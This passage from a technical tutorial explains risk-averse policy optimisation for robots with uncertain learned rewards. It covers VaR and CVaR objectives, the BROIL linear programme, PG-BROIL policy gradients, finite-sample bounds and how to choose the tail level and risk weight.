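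For one of the paper's test settings, a grid of 100 tiles with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.9, the limit is about nine trillion queries. In the experiment, the robot met the criterion within 50. The paper doesn't claim that the limit is tight. The theorem is useful in practice because it shows that the method won't get stuck, which happened to an earlier one. That method queried the places where the demonstrator's actions were least predictable, and in a grid with a jail cell it queried the cell forever, because no action there makes any difference.

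The result within 50 queries came from a variant that gives more weight to states the robot is likely to visit. It did better than both plain PAC-EIG and the 2019 VaR method on this grid, which had only two possible starting tiles. On a 64-tile grid where the robot could start anywhere, the VaR method roughly matched the new methods.

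## Step four: finding a policy that does well in the tail

Step three bounds the performance of a policy the engineer already has. If the bound is too poor, the engineer can collect more demonstrations or look for a policy that performs better under the unfavourable hypotheses. Searching over all policies takes much more computation than scoring one, and the choice between VaR and CVaR now determines whether the search is practical.

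### Why VaR is hard to optimise

Maximising VaR means finding the policy that reaches or exceeds the highest possible value y with probability α. Delage and Mannor studied this problem as percentile optimisation. If the distribution of rewards can have any shape, the problem is NP-hard, as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time.

The source of the difficulty is easiest to see with a finite list of hypotheses. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, write the problem as a mixed-integer programme, which combines ordinary variables with yes/no ones. They minimise costs. The equivalent for rewards is

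**maximise y, subject to: value under hypothesis i ≥ y − M·bᵢ for every i, and Σ pᵢbᵢ ≤ 1 − α**

Here bᵢ is 1 if the policy is allowed to fall short of y under hypothesis i and 0 otherwise, and M is large enough that the requirement has no effect when bᵢ is 1. The solver has to choose which hypotheses to exempt. With 1,000 equally probable samples and α = 0.95, it can exempt 50, and there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose them. Good solvers rule out most of these without trying them, but they may still take too long.

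Meraklı and Küçükyavuz planned supplies for disaster relief with both transitions and costs uncertain, a setting where even the average is NP-hard to optimise. If only the rewards are uncertain, the average is easy to optimise, and all the difficulty comes from the yes/no choices.

Improving a policy in small steps doesn't avoid this. In the earlier example, the lawn and the gravel path are each disastrous under a different 4% of hypotheses. Always taking the same one, whichever it is, has a VaR of 0 at α = 0.95, while dividing the trips equally has a VaR of −50. A search that starts at one good policy therefore has to pass through worse ones to reach the other. With CVaR, a mixture of two policies always scores at least as well as the corresponding weighted average of their scores, so a mixture that no small change can improve is already the best one.

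The exception is when rewards have a Gaussian distribution. VaR is then the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, and maximising it is a second-order cone programme, which commercial software solves efficiently. Posteriors learned from demonstrations are rarely Gaussian, because they may have several peaks and because fixing the length of the weight vector confines the weights to a surface.

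In *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) still prefer VaR because it is easier to estimate. They simulated a choice between two actions, one better by a set amount, with 1,000 heavy-tailed reward samples for each. Comparing estimated VaRs identified the better action more often than comparing estimated CVaRs, and the advantage grew as the tails got heavier. To keep the optimisation practical, they start from a distribution with a bell-like shape and guard against every distribution within a set distance of it. They prove that this is equivalent to solving the original problem at a stricter tail level. In their experiments, the method beat BROIL on both average value and VaR, but they did not compare the methods on CVaR, which BROIL optimises.

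### The linear programme, line by line

BROIL, the method of Brown and colleagues, maximises

**λ × (average policy value) + (1 − λ) × CVaR**

With a risk weight λ of 1, the method returns the best policy for the average reward, and with λ = 0 it optimises only for the tail. Brown and colleagues formulate the problem as a linear programme, in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Fast and reliable solvers exist for such problems.

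Under hypothesis i, a policy's value is Rᵢ · u, the sum of its occupancies weighted by the rewards that the hypothesis assigns to them. The occupancy u(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the robot takes action a in state s. The value is not a weighted sum of the policy's action probabilities, because changing the action in one state changes how often the robot reaches the others.

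The programme chooses the occupancies u, a threshold σ and one shortfall zᵢ per hypothesis:

**maximise λ × Σ pᵢ(Rᵢ · u) + (1 − λ) × [σ − Σ pᵢzᵢ ÷ (1 − α)]**

subject to

1. **zᵢ ≥ σ − Rᵢ · u** for every hypothesis i
2. **zᵢ ≥ 0** for every hypothesis i
3. **Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ × Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′)** for every state s
4. **u(s, a) ≥ 0** for every state and action

The bracket in the objective is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR from step two. That formula counts the shortfall below σ only when it is positive, which makes it nonlinear. Lines 1 and 2 keep the programme linear by requiring zᵢ to be at least the shortfall and at least zero. Since a larger zᵢ only lowers the objective, the solver sets zᵢ to the higher of the two limits. The programme can be solved in polynomial time because zᵢ is a continuous variable, which replaces the yes/no variable in the VaR problem.

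Line 3 is the flow constraint. The left side is the total number of visits to state s. The right side is the probability p₀(s) of starting in s plus the discounted arrivals from other states, where P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. Without this constraint, the solver could assign all the occupancy to a high-reward state that the robot can't reach. With γ = 0.95, the occupancies always sum to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20.

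The appendix to the BROIL paper has a plus sign in front of the programme's shortfall term. It must be a minus, as in the paper's main text. With a plus, raising the shortfalls would raise the objective without limit.

The policy follows from the occupancies by division:

**probability of action a in state s = u(s, a) ÷ (total occupancy of s)**

If the solution assigns an occupancy of 1.5 to replacing a worn machine part and 0.5 to leaving it alone, the policy replaces the part 75% of the time.

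Solving a 60-by-60 grid took about two minutes on a laptop. Brown and colleagues compare this with two hours for an earlier method on a grid of similar size. The earlier method solved a harder problem, optimising CVaR over chance in the environment with a known reward. In that problem, the best action can depend on how much reward the agent has collected so far, so the planner has to track the running total. When the uncertainty is about the reward, the objective depends only on the occupancies, and a policy that depends only on the current state can achieve any occupancies that a policy with a memory can.

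### Value or margin over the demonstrator

To optimise the margin over the demonstrator, the engineer replaces Rᵢ · u with Rᵢ · u − wᵢ · μ, where μ holds the demonstrator's feature counts, estimated from the recorded runs. Under each hypothesis, the subtracted term doesn't depend on the policy, so it lowers every policy's average equally, and at λ = 1 the two versions give the same policy. The subtraction affects the tail because it changes which hypotheses are in the tail. A hypothesis that heavily penalises every route is among the worst for plain value, but it may drop out of the tail if the demonstrator would have lost just as much.

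On the floor of red and white tiles, the value version crossed one red tile at λ = 0 and the margin version crossed none. Brown and colleagues found that the margin version became more likely to take the shortcut through red as λ rose.

In one state, the value version also chose a different action from the demonstrator. The likelihood used β = 10, which allows for occasional mistakes, so the posterior included reward functions under which the demonstrated action was a mistake. A larger β made the policy match every demonstrated action.

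LPAL and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning are both designed to reproduce the demonstrator's feature counts. LPAL does this against a worst-case choice of weights, and it produced the erratic routes described earlier. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning matches the counts while keeping the actions as random as possible. With this method, the robot sometimes went through red and sometimes moved away from the exit. The margin version of BROIL did better than both in average value and in the tail, though only on the posterior it was optimised against.

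### Why the best tail policy may randomise

Another test involved a factory with many machines. Each machine passes through four stages of ageing, and at each stage the factory can replace worn parts or do nothing. The cost of replacement is fairly predictable. Doing nothing is cheaper on average, but its cost has a tail that lengthens as the machine ages. There were no demonstrations, so Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and set α to 0.99, which puts 20 of them in the tail.

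With λ = 1, the factory never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it always replaced parts at the last stage, and did so with some probability at the second and third stages. Values in between improved CVaR a lot and lowered average performance only a little.

An ordinary planning problem always has a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state. CVaR can favour a mixture of actions when different actions fail under different hypotheses. In the lawn and gravel example, if a share q of trips crosses the lawn and q is at least one half, CVaR is −(20 + 60q). It is −80 if every trip crosses the lawn and rises to −50 at an equal split, where the two disasters are equally bad. If q drops below one half, the gravel disaster becomes the worse one and CVaR falls again.

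The linear programme also limits how much the policy mixes actions. Many solvers return a corner of the set of allowed solutions, where there are at most as many nonzero variables as constraints. So if k hypotheses tie exactly at the threshold σ, the policy needs at most k − 1 actions beyond one per state. In the equal split, two hypotheses tie at −50 and the policy uses one extra action.

The mixture limits losses when it is spread over many cases. In a factory with thousands of machines, a replacement probability of 30% means replacing parts in about 30% of them, which limits the loss if neglect turns out to be expensive. A robot that makes one trip gets no such protection, because a coin toss doesn't change its chance of disaster. Ruan and colleagues add that randomised policies are hard to evaluate after deployment, hard to reproduce, and unworkable in some areas of medicine. An engineer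 who rules them out has to add yes/no variables for the actions, which makes the problem slower to solve than the linear programme.

### From a linear programme to policy gradients

BROIL's linear programme can't handle a robot arm, which has no finite list of states and actions. Javed and colleagues replaced the linear programme with a policy gradient method, which runs a policy with adjustable parameters, often a neural network, and changes the parameters to make actions with good results more likely. PG-BROIL repeats these steps:

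1. Run the current policy and record a batch of trajectories (rollouts).
2. Score the same rollouts under every reward hypothesis. The average score under hypothesis i is an estimate of the policy value vᵢ.
3. Find σ as in step two, by inserting each vᵢ into the CVaR formula and keeping the one that gives the highest result.
4. Give each hypothesis a weight, which is larger if the policy does badly under it.
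5. Take one policy gradient step using the weighted hypotheses.

The weights come from differentiating the objective. The gradient of the average value is Σ pᵢ∇vᵢ, where ∇vᵢ is the direction in which the parameters should move to raise the value under hypothesis i. For the CVaR part, σ is already at its best setting, so the gradient treats it as fixed. What remains is the shortfall of the hypotheses at or below σ, and reducing it means raising their values. Together this gives

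**weight of hypothesis i = pᵢ × [λ + (1 − λ) ÷ (1 − α) if vᵢ ≤ σ, or λ otherwise]**

In the navigation task with grey patches, a robot that drives through them does worst under the hypothesis with a payoff of −500, which has a probability of 5%. The experiment uses α = 0.96. At that level, this hypothesis accounts for 28% of the total weight when λ is 0.8, 84% when λ is 0.2, and all of it when λ is 0.

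The policy gradient is linear in the reward, so each step is an ordinary policy gradient step on a single reward function, the weighted average of the hypotheses. This average is roughly the adversary's reward from step two, recalculated each time the policy changes. Scoring under many hypotheses takes extra computation but no extra rollouts, which usually take more resources than scoring.

Unlike the linear programme, the method is not guaranteed to find the best policy. It searches over the parameters of a neural network, where CVaR can have local maxima that are not global, so it may stop at a policy that is only locally best. The linear programme avoids this problem because it optimises over occupancies, where every local maximum of CVaR is global.

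### Picking up trash and boxing

In Javed and colleagues' main test, a simulated robot called TrashBot was meant to collect trash in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. It learned from only three comparisons, each between two runs that one of the researchers had steered by hand. Its reward hypotheses were weighted sums of three features: being in the white area, being in the grey area, and picking up trash. The better runs collected more trash but also spent more time in the white area, so the comparisons didn't show whether the person cared about the trash or the location.

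| Method | What it learns from the evidence | Trash collected | Steps in grey area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Demonstrated actions | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GAIL | Behaviour that resembles the demonstrations | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| RAIL | As GAIL, but averse to chance | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Preference-based reinforcement learning | One best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Bayesian REX | Average reward of the posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 |
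| PG-BROIL (α = 0.95, λ = 0.8) | Average and tail of the posterior | 8.4 | 0.1 |

The figures are averages over 10 training runs with 100 test episodes of 100 steps each. The most informative comparison is with Bayesian REX, because PG-BROIL used the same method to infer its posterior. The average reward gave about the same weight to being in the white area as to picking up trash, so the robot had little incentive to do more than stay in the white area. Many hypotheses gave the white area a negative weight, so a robot that only stayed there did badly under them. PG-BROIL gave these hypotheses extra influence for as long as the robot did badly under them.

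Risk aversion may not fully explain the gap. If the white feature stays on while the robot picks up trash, a robot that never leaves the white area gets the same reward for its location however much trash it collects. The best policy under the average reward would then collect trash too, and the gap would reflect how easily the training algorithm learned from each reward. Javed and colleagues similarly suggest that preference-based learning got stuck in a local optimum.

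The low figure for the grey area is also less certain than the one for trash. In separate runs reported in the appendix, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces of trash but spent 2.0 steps in the grey area. GAIL, with 82 times as much practice, collected 3.3 pieces and spent 0.35 steps there.

The second game was Atari Boxing. The evidence was three comparisons among four runs by a barely trained agent, and the features recorded whether the player landed a hit, took a hit, or kept away from the opponent. The average and best-fitting rewards put a high weight on landing hits and little weight on the risk of taking them, so agents trained on these rewards stayed close to the opponent and exposed themselves to hits. With α = 0.9 and λ = 0.3, PG-BROIL landed 23.9 more hits than it took, while the other methods' margins ranged from −15.0 to 1.7. The difference is large, but it comes from only three training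 runs, and the standard deviation was 13.5. PG-BROIL also did best with a simulated robot arm in surroundings that differed from those in the demonstrations.

For both games, the PG-BROIL result is the one for the best λ. According to the appendix, Javed and colleagues thinned the posterior to 20 samples, so the tail contains one hypothesis at α = 0.95 and two at α = 0.9. These experiments show that extra weight on a few unfavourable hypotheses can help a great deal, but they provide little evidence about whether the method estimates CVaR accurately.

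### Instability when only the tail counts

Training sometimes became unstable when λ was close to 0. In the navigation task, the policy for λ = 0 had a worse average value than the policy for λ = 0.2. It also had a worse CVaR, even though CVaR was the only thing it was meant to optimise. Javed and colleagues suspect the cause is that hypotheses enter and leave the tail abruptly.

Their version of CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole on a track, shows how this can happen. The reward is the cart's position, which is negative to the left of the centre, times an unknown number b with seven equally likely values from −1 to 0.2. When the cart is on the left, the worst hypothesis is b = 0.2, which rewards moving right. Once the cart passes the centre, the worst hypothesis is b = −1, which rewards moving left five times as strongly. With λ = 0, the update follows only the worst hypothesis, so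 it reverses whenever the cart's average position crosses the centre. The centre is also the safest position, so training has to settle at the point where the update reverses.

Abruptness may not be the only cause, since the smooth entropic risk measure gave similar results. The tail also contains few hypotheses, which makes the updates noisy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the corresponding result for risk from chance, showing that if the tail is a share ε of the outcomes, a CVaR estimate from N samples is effectively based on only εN of them. For linear rewards, the simplest remedy is to keep thousands of hypotheses instead of 20. Their weighted average is still a single weight vector, so each update takes barely any more computation.

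### Which newer methods would carry over

Most recent work on CVaR policy gradients assumes a known reward and deals with randomness in the environment. The tail is then the worst rollouts, and the standard method learns only from those. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes three resulting problems. The method discards most of the data, it cannot learn from successes because good rollouts never enter the calculation, and its gradient vanishes if the worst rollouts are all equally bad, as often happens early in training.

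These problems mostly don't arise in PG-BROIL, where the tail consists of hypotheses and every rollout is scored under each of them. A rollout that does well under a tail hypothesis still makes its actions more likely. Techniques that mainly fix the three problems therefore help less here.

*Return Capping* (2025) caps each rollout's total reward at a threshold and then learns from all the rollouts. Applying the same cap to the policy's value under each reward hypothesis reproduces PG-BROIL's update, because hypotheses where the value exceeds the cap contribute nothing to the gradient.

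Luo and Delage add a second term to the objective, the average of the quantiles within the tail. This average equals CVaR, but their method can improve it step by step using all the data. In a maze with a short route of unpredictable reward and a longer safe one, the standard method failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return capping reached high rewards but did not settle on the safe route in every run, while the new method settled on it quickly. The new method also did best at landing a simulated lunar craft and balancing a pendulum.

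The quantile term would not transfer directly to reward uncertainty. To decide how cautious to be at each step, the training algorithm compares the reward received so far with the reward it expected, and a robot that doesn't know its reward function has no record of the reward it has received. The method also assumes that randomness is drawn anew at each step, while a reward hypothesis stays the same for the whole run. On the tiled floor, the method could help a robot handle slips but not an unknown penalty for red tiles.

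An older remedy that is easy to apply here is to train for average performance first, then move gradually towards the intended tail level. With PG-BROIL, this means raising α or lowering λ during training, which might reduce the instability near λ = 0. *Return Capping* warns that the policy may get stuck if the best average policy and the best tail policy are very different. For example, a robot that has thoroughly learned the shortcut may never try the detour.

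The closest match is *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (Wang, Lin and Zhou, 2025), which also optimises CVaR over a Bayesian posterior, but over transition probabilities instead of rewards. Its gradient has the same form as PG-BROIL's, with a weight of 1 ÷ (1 − α) on the tail and 0 elsewhere. The paper also proves a convergence rate, which PG-BROIL lacks. The error in reaching a locally optimal policy shrinks with the square root of the number of updates and of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many of both. Deriving the gradient mainly requires the loss to vary smoothly with the policy and the unknown parameters. Linear rewards with bounded weights meet the requirement on the parameters, so the result should extend to them with little change.

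### Re-scoring the policy on fresh samples

The optimiser uses a list of samples from the posterior and treats it as the whole distribution, a method called sample average approximation. The CVaR it computes for its chosen policy is therefore too favourable on average, even if the prior and likelihood are exactly right.

Part of the error would exist even without optimisation. For a policy whose value is normally distributed, CVaR at α = 0.95 lies 2.06 standard deviations below the mean. With 20 samples, the estimate is the lowest sample, which on average lies only 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. This error shrinks quickly as the number of samples grows.

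The larger part of the overestimate comes from selection. Suppose a robot must choose one of 100 routes, and each route is worth −100 under a different 1% of hypotheses and 0 under the rest. Every route has a true CVaR of −20 at α = 0.95. If the engineer draws 20 samples, at least 80 routes show no disasters, so the optimiser picks one of those and reports a CVaR of 0. With 2,000 samples, a typical route shows 20 disasters, but the optimiser picks the route with the fewest, about 10, and reports −10. The samples are correct in both cases, and the chosen route is no safer than the rest.

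Ruan and colleagues use the same effect to explain why policies optimised on small samples disappoint in use. It is strongest when the optimiser has many policies to choose from and few samples in the tail. The factory test had 20 samples in its tail, and TrashBot had one. TrashBot's published results are counts of actual pieces of trash, so they don't depend on an estimated CVaR.

The remedy is to fix the policy first and then draw new samples from the posterior:

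1. Start a separate Markov chain, or set aside a block of samples before the optimisation. Taking alternate entries from one chain is not enough, because neighbouring entries are nearly identical.
2. If the policy's feature counts come from rollouts, run the policy again to estimate them, since the optimiser may also have benefited from lucky rollouts.
3. Calculate the policy's value under every new sample, and apply the adjusted quantile from step three.

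The counting argument behind that adjustment assumes that each sample falls below the true VaR independently with a known probability. This holds for the new samples but not for those used in the optimisation, because the optimiser chose the policy to do well on them. In the example with 100 routes, 2,000 new samples would contain about 20 disasters for the chosen route and give a CVaR close to −20.

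Bayesian REX can draw a new set of samples in minutes. A sampler that solves a planning problem for every proposal may take days, so it is faster to set some samples aside at the start. If the new score is much worse than the old one, the engineer should optimise again with a longer list of samples. An engineer who re-scores ten policies with different values of λ and keeps the best has used the second set of samples to choose a policy, and needs a third set for the final bound.

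## Step five: setting the tail level and the weight on the average

The optimisers in step four need a confidence level α and a risk weight λ, neither of which can be derived from the posterior. α determines which hypotheses count as the bad ones, and λ determines how much average value the engineer will give up to do better under them. Published experiments mostly use an α between 0.9 and 0.99, but their values of λ cover most of the range from 0 to 1.

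### What each setting controls

At α = 0 the tail contains every hypothesis, so CVaR equals the average and λ makes no difference. As α rises, the tail shrinks towards the worst hypothesis. With N equally weighted samples, CVaR becomes the single worst sample at α = 1 − 1/N, and raising α further changes nothing. Javed and colleagues kept 20 samples for their trash-collecting robot, so α values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 would all have given the same CVaR.

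λ works as an exchange rate. An optimiser that maximises λ × average + (1 − λ) × CVaR gives up one unit of average value only if CVaR rises by at least λ ÷ (1 − λ) units. That is 1 unit at λ = 0.5, 4 units at λ = 0.8 and 99 units at λ = 0.99.

The two settings also interact, because step four multiplies the probability of each tail hypothesis by λ + (1 − λ) ÷ (1 − α). At α = 0.95, this factor is 20 if λ is 0, 10.5 if λ is 0.5, and 4.8 if λ is 0.8. On the tiled floor, the robot takes the detour once the factor times the chance of a severe penalty exceeds 6.25%, so it switches at a chance of about 0.3%, 0.6% or 1.3%, respectively. Pure CVaR at α = 0.905 would also switch at about 0.6%. A robot with α set to 0.95 can therefore be very cautious or fairly relaxed, depending on λ.

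### When the choice decides the route

The grey patches from step two have an average payoff of 5 and a 5% chance of a payoff of −500. If the detour around them carries no penalty, staying out is worth 0. Under pure CVaR, the robot then enters only if α is at most 0.1, which means a "tail" containing at least 90% of the probability. With a blend, it enters if λ is high enough for the gain of 5 in the average to outweigh the loss in CVaR. The table also shows the results for detour penalties of 20 and 100.

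| α | CVaR of entering | Enters if λ exceeds (free detour) | Detour costs 20 | Detour costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −500 | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.792 |
| 0.9 | −270 | 0.982 | 0.909 | 0.618 |
| 0.8 | −135 | 0.964 | 0.821 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | −38 | 0.884 | 0.419 | always enters |

If the detour carries no penalty, the robot takes it at almost any setting, so the choice of α and λ matters little. If the penalty is 100 and λ = 0.7, changing α from 0.95 to 0.9 reverses the robot's behaviour. Going round also carried a penalty in Javed and colleagues' simulation, where the robot was already cutting through part of the grey area at λ = 0.45.

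The thresholds don't carry over to other tasks. In another of their simulations, a robot arm can pass through a red region that brings a bonus of 2 with probability 0.8, a penalty of 2 with probability 0.1, and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.9 the average is 1.4 and CVaR is −2, so if staying out is worth 0, the arm enters once λ exceeds 0.59. At the same α, with λ = 0.8, the arm would enter the red region, but the navigating robot would stay out of the patches if the detour were free.

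### Severity, convention and other grounds

The most common argument is that α should be high, and λ low, where mistakes are severe or impossible to undo. Brown and colleagues suggest pure CVaR for driving and medicine, and a blend for a robot that vacuums office carpets. A user who dislikes what the vacuum cleaner did can correct it the next day. But this argument doesn't determine exact values, such as whether a surgical robot needs an α of 0.95 or 0.99. Following it too far can also make a system overly cautious, like the autonomous car Brown and colleagues warn about, which never merges onto a busy highway.

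Extra caution can also count severity twice. If the rewards already reflect how bad each outcome is, the average takes severity into account, and extra caution needs some other justification. But scaling rewards to unit length removes any way to represent outcomes as mattering a thousand times more under one hypothesis than under another. Extra caution then partly makes up for the lost information, though restoring it would be better where the engineer has it.

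The adversary from step two gives a more precise way to choose α. It can raise any posterior probability by a factor of up to 1 ÷ (1 − α), or 20 at α = 0.95, so an engineer who can estimate how wrong the probabilities might be can work backwards to α. Suppose one reasonable prior leads to a 1% chance that red tiles are terrible, and another leads to 8%. An engineer who uses the first prior should then set α to at least 1 − 1/8, or 0.875, to allow for the factor of 8. But the real error may be far larger than the largest ratio among a few priors.

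Blending also weakens this protection. At α = 0.95 and λ = 0.8, the adversary can raise a probability by a factor of at most 4.8 and lower one by at most 20%. So if the correct posterior would nearly rule out a hypothesis that the robot relies on, the blended score no longer guarantees anything about the robot's average value.

Many engineers set the tail level by convention. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* describes a 5% tail as a common choice that gives meaningful guarantees without too much conservatism, and Brown and colleagues call values from 0.9 upwards typical. Engineers often use finance as a model. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) describes how the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk in 2014. However, a bank sees a new trading result every day and can check how often its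 losses exceed the stated level. A robot's owner has only one reward function, so they can't build up a similar record to check a 5% tail of reward hypotheses.

An organisation may instead have a service target. In Meraklı and Küçükyavuz's disaster-relief problem, VaR at level α is the budget that covers the expected costs with probability α, so a relief agency that wants its budget to suffice in 95% of cases has already chosen α = 0.95. This works for VaR because its α is the probability of meeting the target, but a service target does not translate directly into a level for CVaR.

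Another idea is to copy the user's own attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) questions this idea. According to the paper, most people are somewhat risk-averse in most circumstances, and it seems natural that an agent acting for them should be too, but it is unclear whether this intuition is correct, how to implement such attitudes, or what would justify doing so. With reward uncertainty, the user usually knows what they want and so doesn't face the robot's gamble, which means that answers to questions about lotteries may have little bearing on α. Majumdar and Pavone point to experiments in which people avoid situations with unknown probabilities. These are closer to the robot's position, but they don't supply a number either.

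Axioms for risk measures don't determine the tail level α or the weight λ on the average. Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that certifies robots and requires each owner to deposit enough money to cover possible damage. They argue that any sensible rule for setting the deposit must have the four properties of coherent risk measures and two more. If two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for both must equal the sum of the separate deposits. If two tasks have the same distribution of costs, they must require the same deposit. These axioms exclude VaR and entropic risk, but they allow the average, the worst case, CVaR at every α, and any blend of the average and CVaR with any weight λ. They also assume that costs are in money, while a reward function learned from demonstrations has no monetary unit.

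### How many samples an extreme tail needs

Computation limits how high α can usefully be set. A bound on VaR from samples needs at least one sample at or beyond the edge of the tail. The chance that N independent samples all miss the tail is α^N, which must be at most 0.05 for 95% sampling confidence. This requires at least 59 samples at α = 0.95, 299 at α = 0.99 and 2,995 at α = 0.999, and with these minimum numbers the bound is the worst sample.

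These numbers are for independent samples, so a Markov chain needs more entries. At PolicyWalk's speed on a grid of 144 tiles, 59 effective samples take about four hours, 299 take about 20 hours, and 2,995 take more than eight days. ValueWalk takes under 40 minutes to produce 2,995.

The factory test in step four used 2,000 samples, so at α = 0.99 only 20 were in the tail. That is enough for a VaR bound, which would use the 13th-lowest value instead of the 20th, but it is a small sample for estimating CVaR, because the average of 20 values depends heavily on the worst two or three.

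### Finite-sample bounds on CVaR

Philip Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller published bounds on CVaR in 2019 that are valid for any number of independent samples. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, rewrote them in a form that is easier to interpret. For policy values, with a tail share t = 1 − α and a lowest possible value a, the lower bound is

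**CVaR ≥ (ε ÷ t) × a + (1 − ε ÷ t) × (average of the worst t − ε share of samples)**

where ε = √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2N). The bound rests on a classical inequality, named after Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which limits how far a sampled distribution can stray from the true one. With confidence 1 − δ, the true probability of falling at or below any given value exceeds the sampled share by at most ε. The bound therefore assumes the worst: a probability of ε sits at the lowest possible value, and the worst samples fill the rest of the tail.

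If ε is as large as the whole tail, only a remains and the samples contribute nothing. Avoiding this takes far more samples than a VaR bound does:

| α | Samples for a VaR bound | Samples before the CVaR bound improves on the lowest possible value | Samples before that value makes up only 10% of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 | 600 | 60,000 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 15,000 | 1.5 million |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 1.5 million | 150 million |

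With 2,000 samples, ε is 0.027. At α = 0.99 the formula is useless, and at α = 0.95 it assigns 55% of the tail to the worst possible outcome. In Brown and Niekum's setting from step three, where regret can't exceed 10, if the sampled regrets in the tail average 1, the upper bound on the CVaR of regret at α = 0.95 is at least 5.9. With 60,000 samples it could fall to about 1.9.

The 2019 paper claimed that its upper bound for losses doesn't depend on the largest possible loss. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects this, explaining that the bound depends on the largest possible loss but not the smallest. Thomas also notes that a bound David B. Brown published in 2007 works better for small tails. At α = 0.99, Brown's bound can become informative after about 2,050 samples instead of 15,000. But it requires losses to have known upper and lower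 limits and a continuous distribution, and the distribution of regret often has a jump at zero.

For small samples, an engineer can get a tighter bound by combining the VaR bound with the limit on regret. The largest of 2,000 independent sampled regrets is at or above VaR at α = 0.9985 with 95% confidence. The engineer assumes the maximum regret beyond that level and the largest sampled regret in the rest of the tail. At α = 0.95, the bound is then 3% of the maximum regret plus 97% of the largest sampled regret. If the largest sampled regret is 3, the bound is 3.2 at α = 0.95 and about 4.1 at α = 0.99. Both bounds are crude, but they are much tighter than 5.9 and take one line of arithmetic.

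None of these bounds applies to problems with no worst possible value, such as the factory, whose costs came from unbounded distributions. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) shows that in such cases VaR bounds need no restriction on the tail, but CVaR bounds require that the tail isn't heavy. Samples can't establish that condition, because the outcomes that would violate it rarely appear.

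Pariente and Indelman's formula also covers errors that more sampling won't fix, because ε can be any limit on the gap between two distributions, such as a fast approximate posterior and the exact one. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to samples from such an approximation. If the approximation is off by up to 2 percentage points in the probability that the policy's value falls below any given level, the engineer has to assign 40% of a 5% tail to the worst possible value. For a 1% tail, the same error makes the bound uninformative. A 1% tail is useful only if the posterior is off by less than one percentage point, which is hard to achieve when it is learned from a few demonstrations.

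### Reading the frontier

An engineer can fix α, solve the problem for many values of λ, and plot each policy's average value against its CVaR, rather than choosing λ in advance. The resulting curve is the efficient frontier. A sharp bend marks a policy beyond which further improvement in CVaR requires a much larger loss of average value.

Suppose the navigating robot has three routes, with α = 0.95:

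| Route | Patches crossed | Cost of extra distance | Average | CVaR | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2 | 0 | 10 | −1,000 | above 0.982 |
| Middle | 1 | 4 | 1 | −504 | 0.958 to 0.982 |
| Long | 0 | 20 | −20 | −20 | below 0.958 |

The straight and middle routes differ by 9 in the average and 496 in CVaR. That is an exchange rate of 55 to 1, and solving λ ÷ (1 − λ) = 55 gives the threshold of 0.982. An engineer who tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 would never find the middle route. It is better to space the exchange rates evenly on a logarithmic scale (1, 3, 10, 30, 100) and to list the distinct policies, as Brown and colleagues did for their tiled floor.

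The visible bend depends on how the engineer scales the axes, and stretching one of them can make a gentle curve look like a corner. Even a real corner shows only where the trade-off between average return and CVaR changes. The middle route might offer a good trade-off, but a CVaR of −504 may still be intolerable. The optimism described in step four also affects the plot, so the points should come from fresh samples.

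### Values of λ chosen after the fact

In Javed and colleagues' experiments with learned rewards, the settings varied widely:

| Task | α | λ | CVaR gain required per unit of average | Tail factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trash collection | 0.95 | 0.8 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Robot arm | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 8.7 |
| Atari Boxing | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 7.3 |

The paper describes the values for trash collection and Boxing as the best ones. For the robot arm, it reports results at λ = 0.15 without explaining the choice. The exchange rates differ by a factor of more than 20, but nothing about the tasks suggests that Boxing needs ten times as much caution as trash collection. When entropic risk replaced CVaR, the best λ for trash collection was 0.7.

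"Best" here means best according to the true objective, such as the game score or the number of pieces of trash collected. Researchers can measure this because they designed the task. A user who needs a posterior over reward functions doesn't know the true one, so they can't choose λ this way.

The choice also exaggerates the method's advantage, since most of the competing methods had no comparable setting to tune on the final score. As a rough estimate, if the standard deviation of 13.5 in Boxing describes the spread between training runs, an average over three runs has a standard error of about 8, and the best of five equally good settings would look about 9 points better than it is. The lead over the next-best method was 22 points, so selection probably doesn't explain all of it. But the result depends on a well-chosen λ, so a user can't count on doing as well.

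Choosing λ by average performance in simulation favours λ = 1, which ignores risk. Suppose an engineer treats each sampled hypothesis in turn as the truth, tests policies for several values of λ, and keeps the value with the best average result. Setting λ = 1 maximises that same average, so another value can score higher only because of noise or a failure of the optimiser. The reason for a lower λ has to be a judgement about harm or doubts about the posterior.

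### A procedure for choosing
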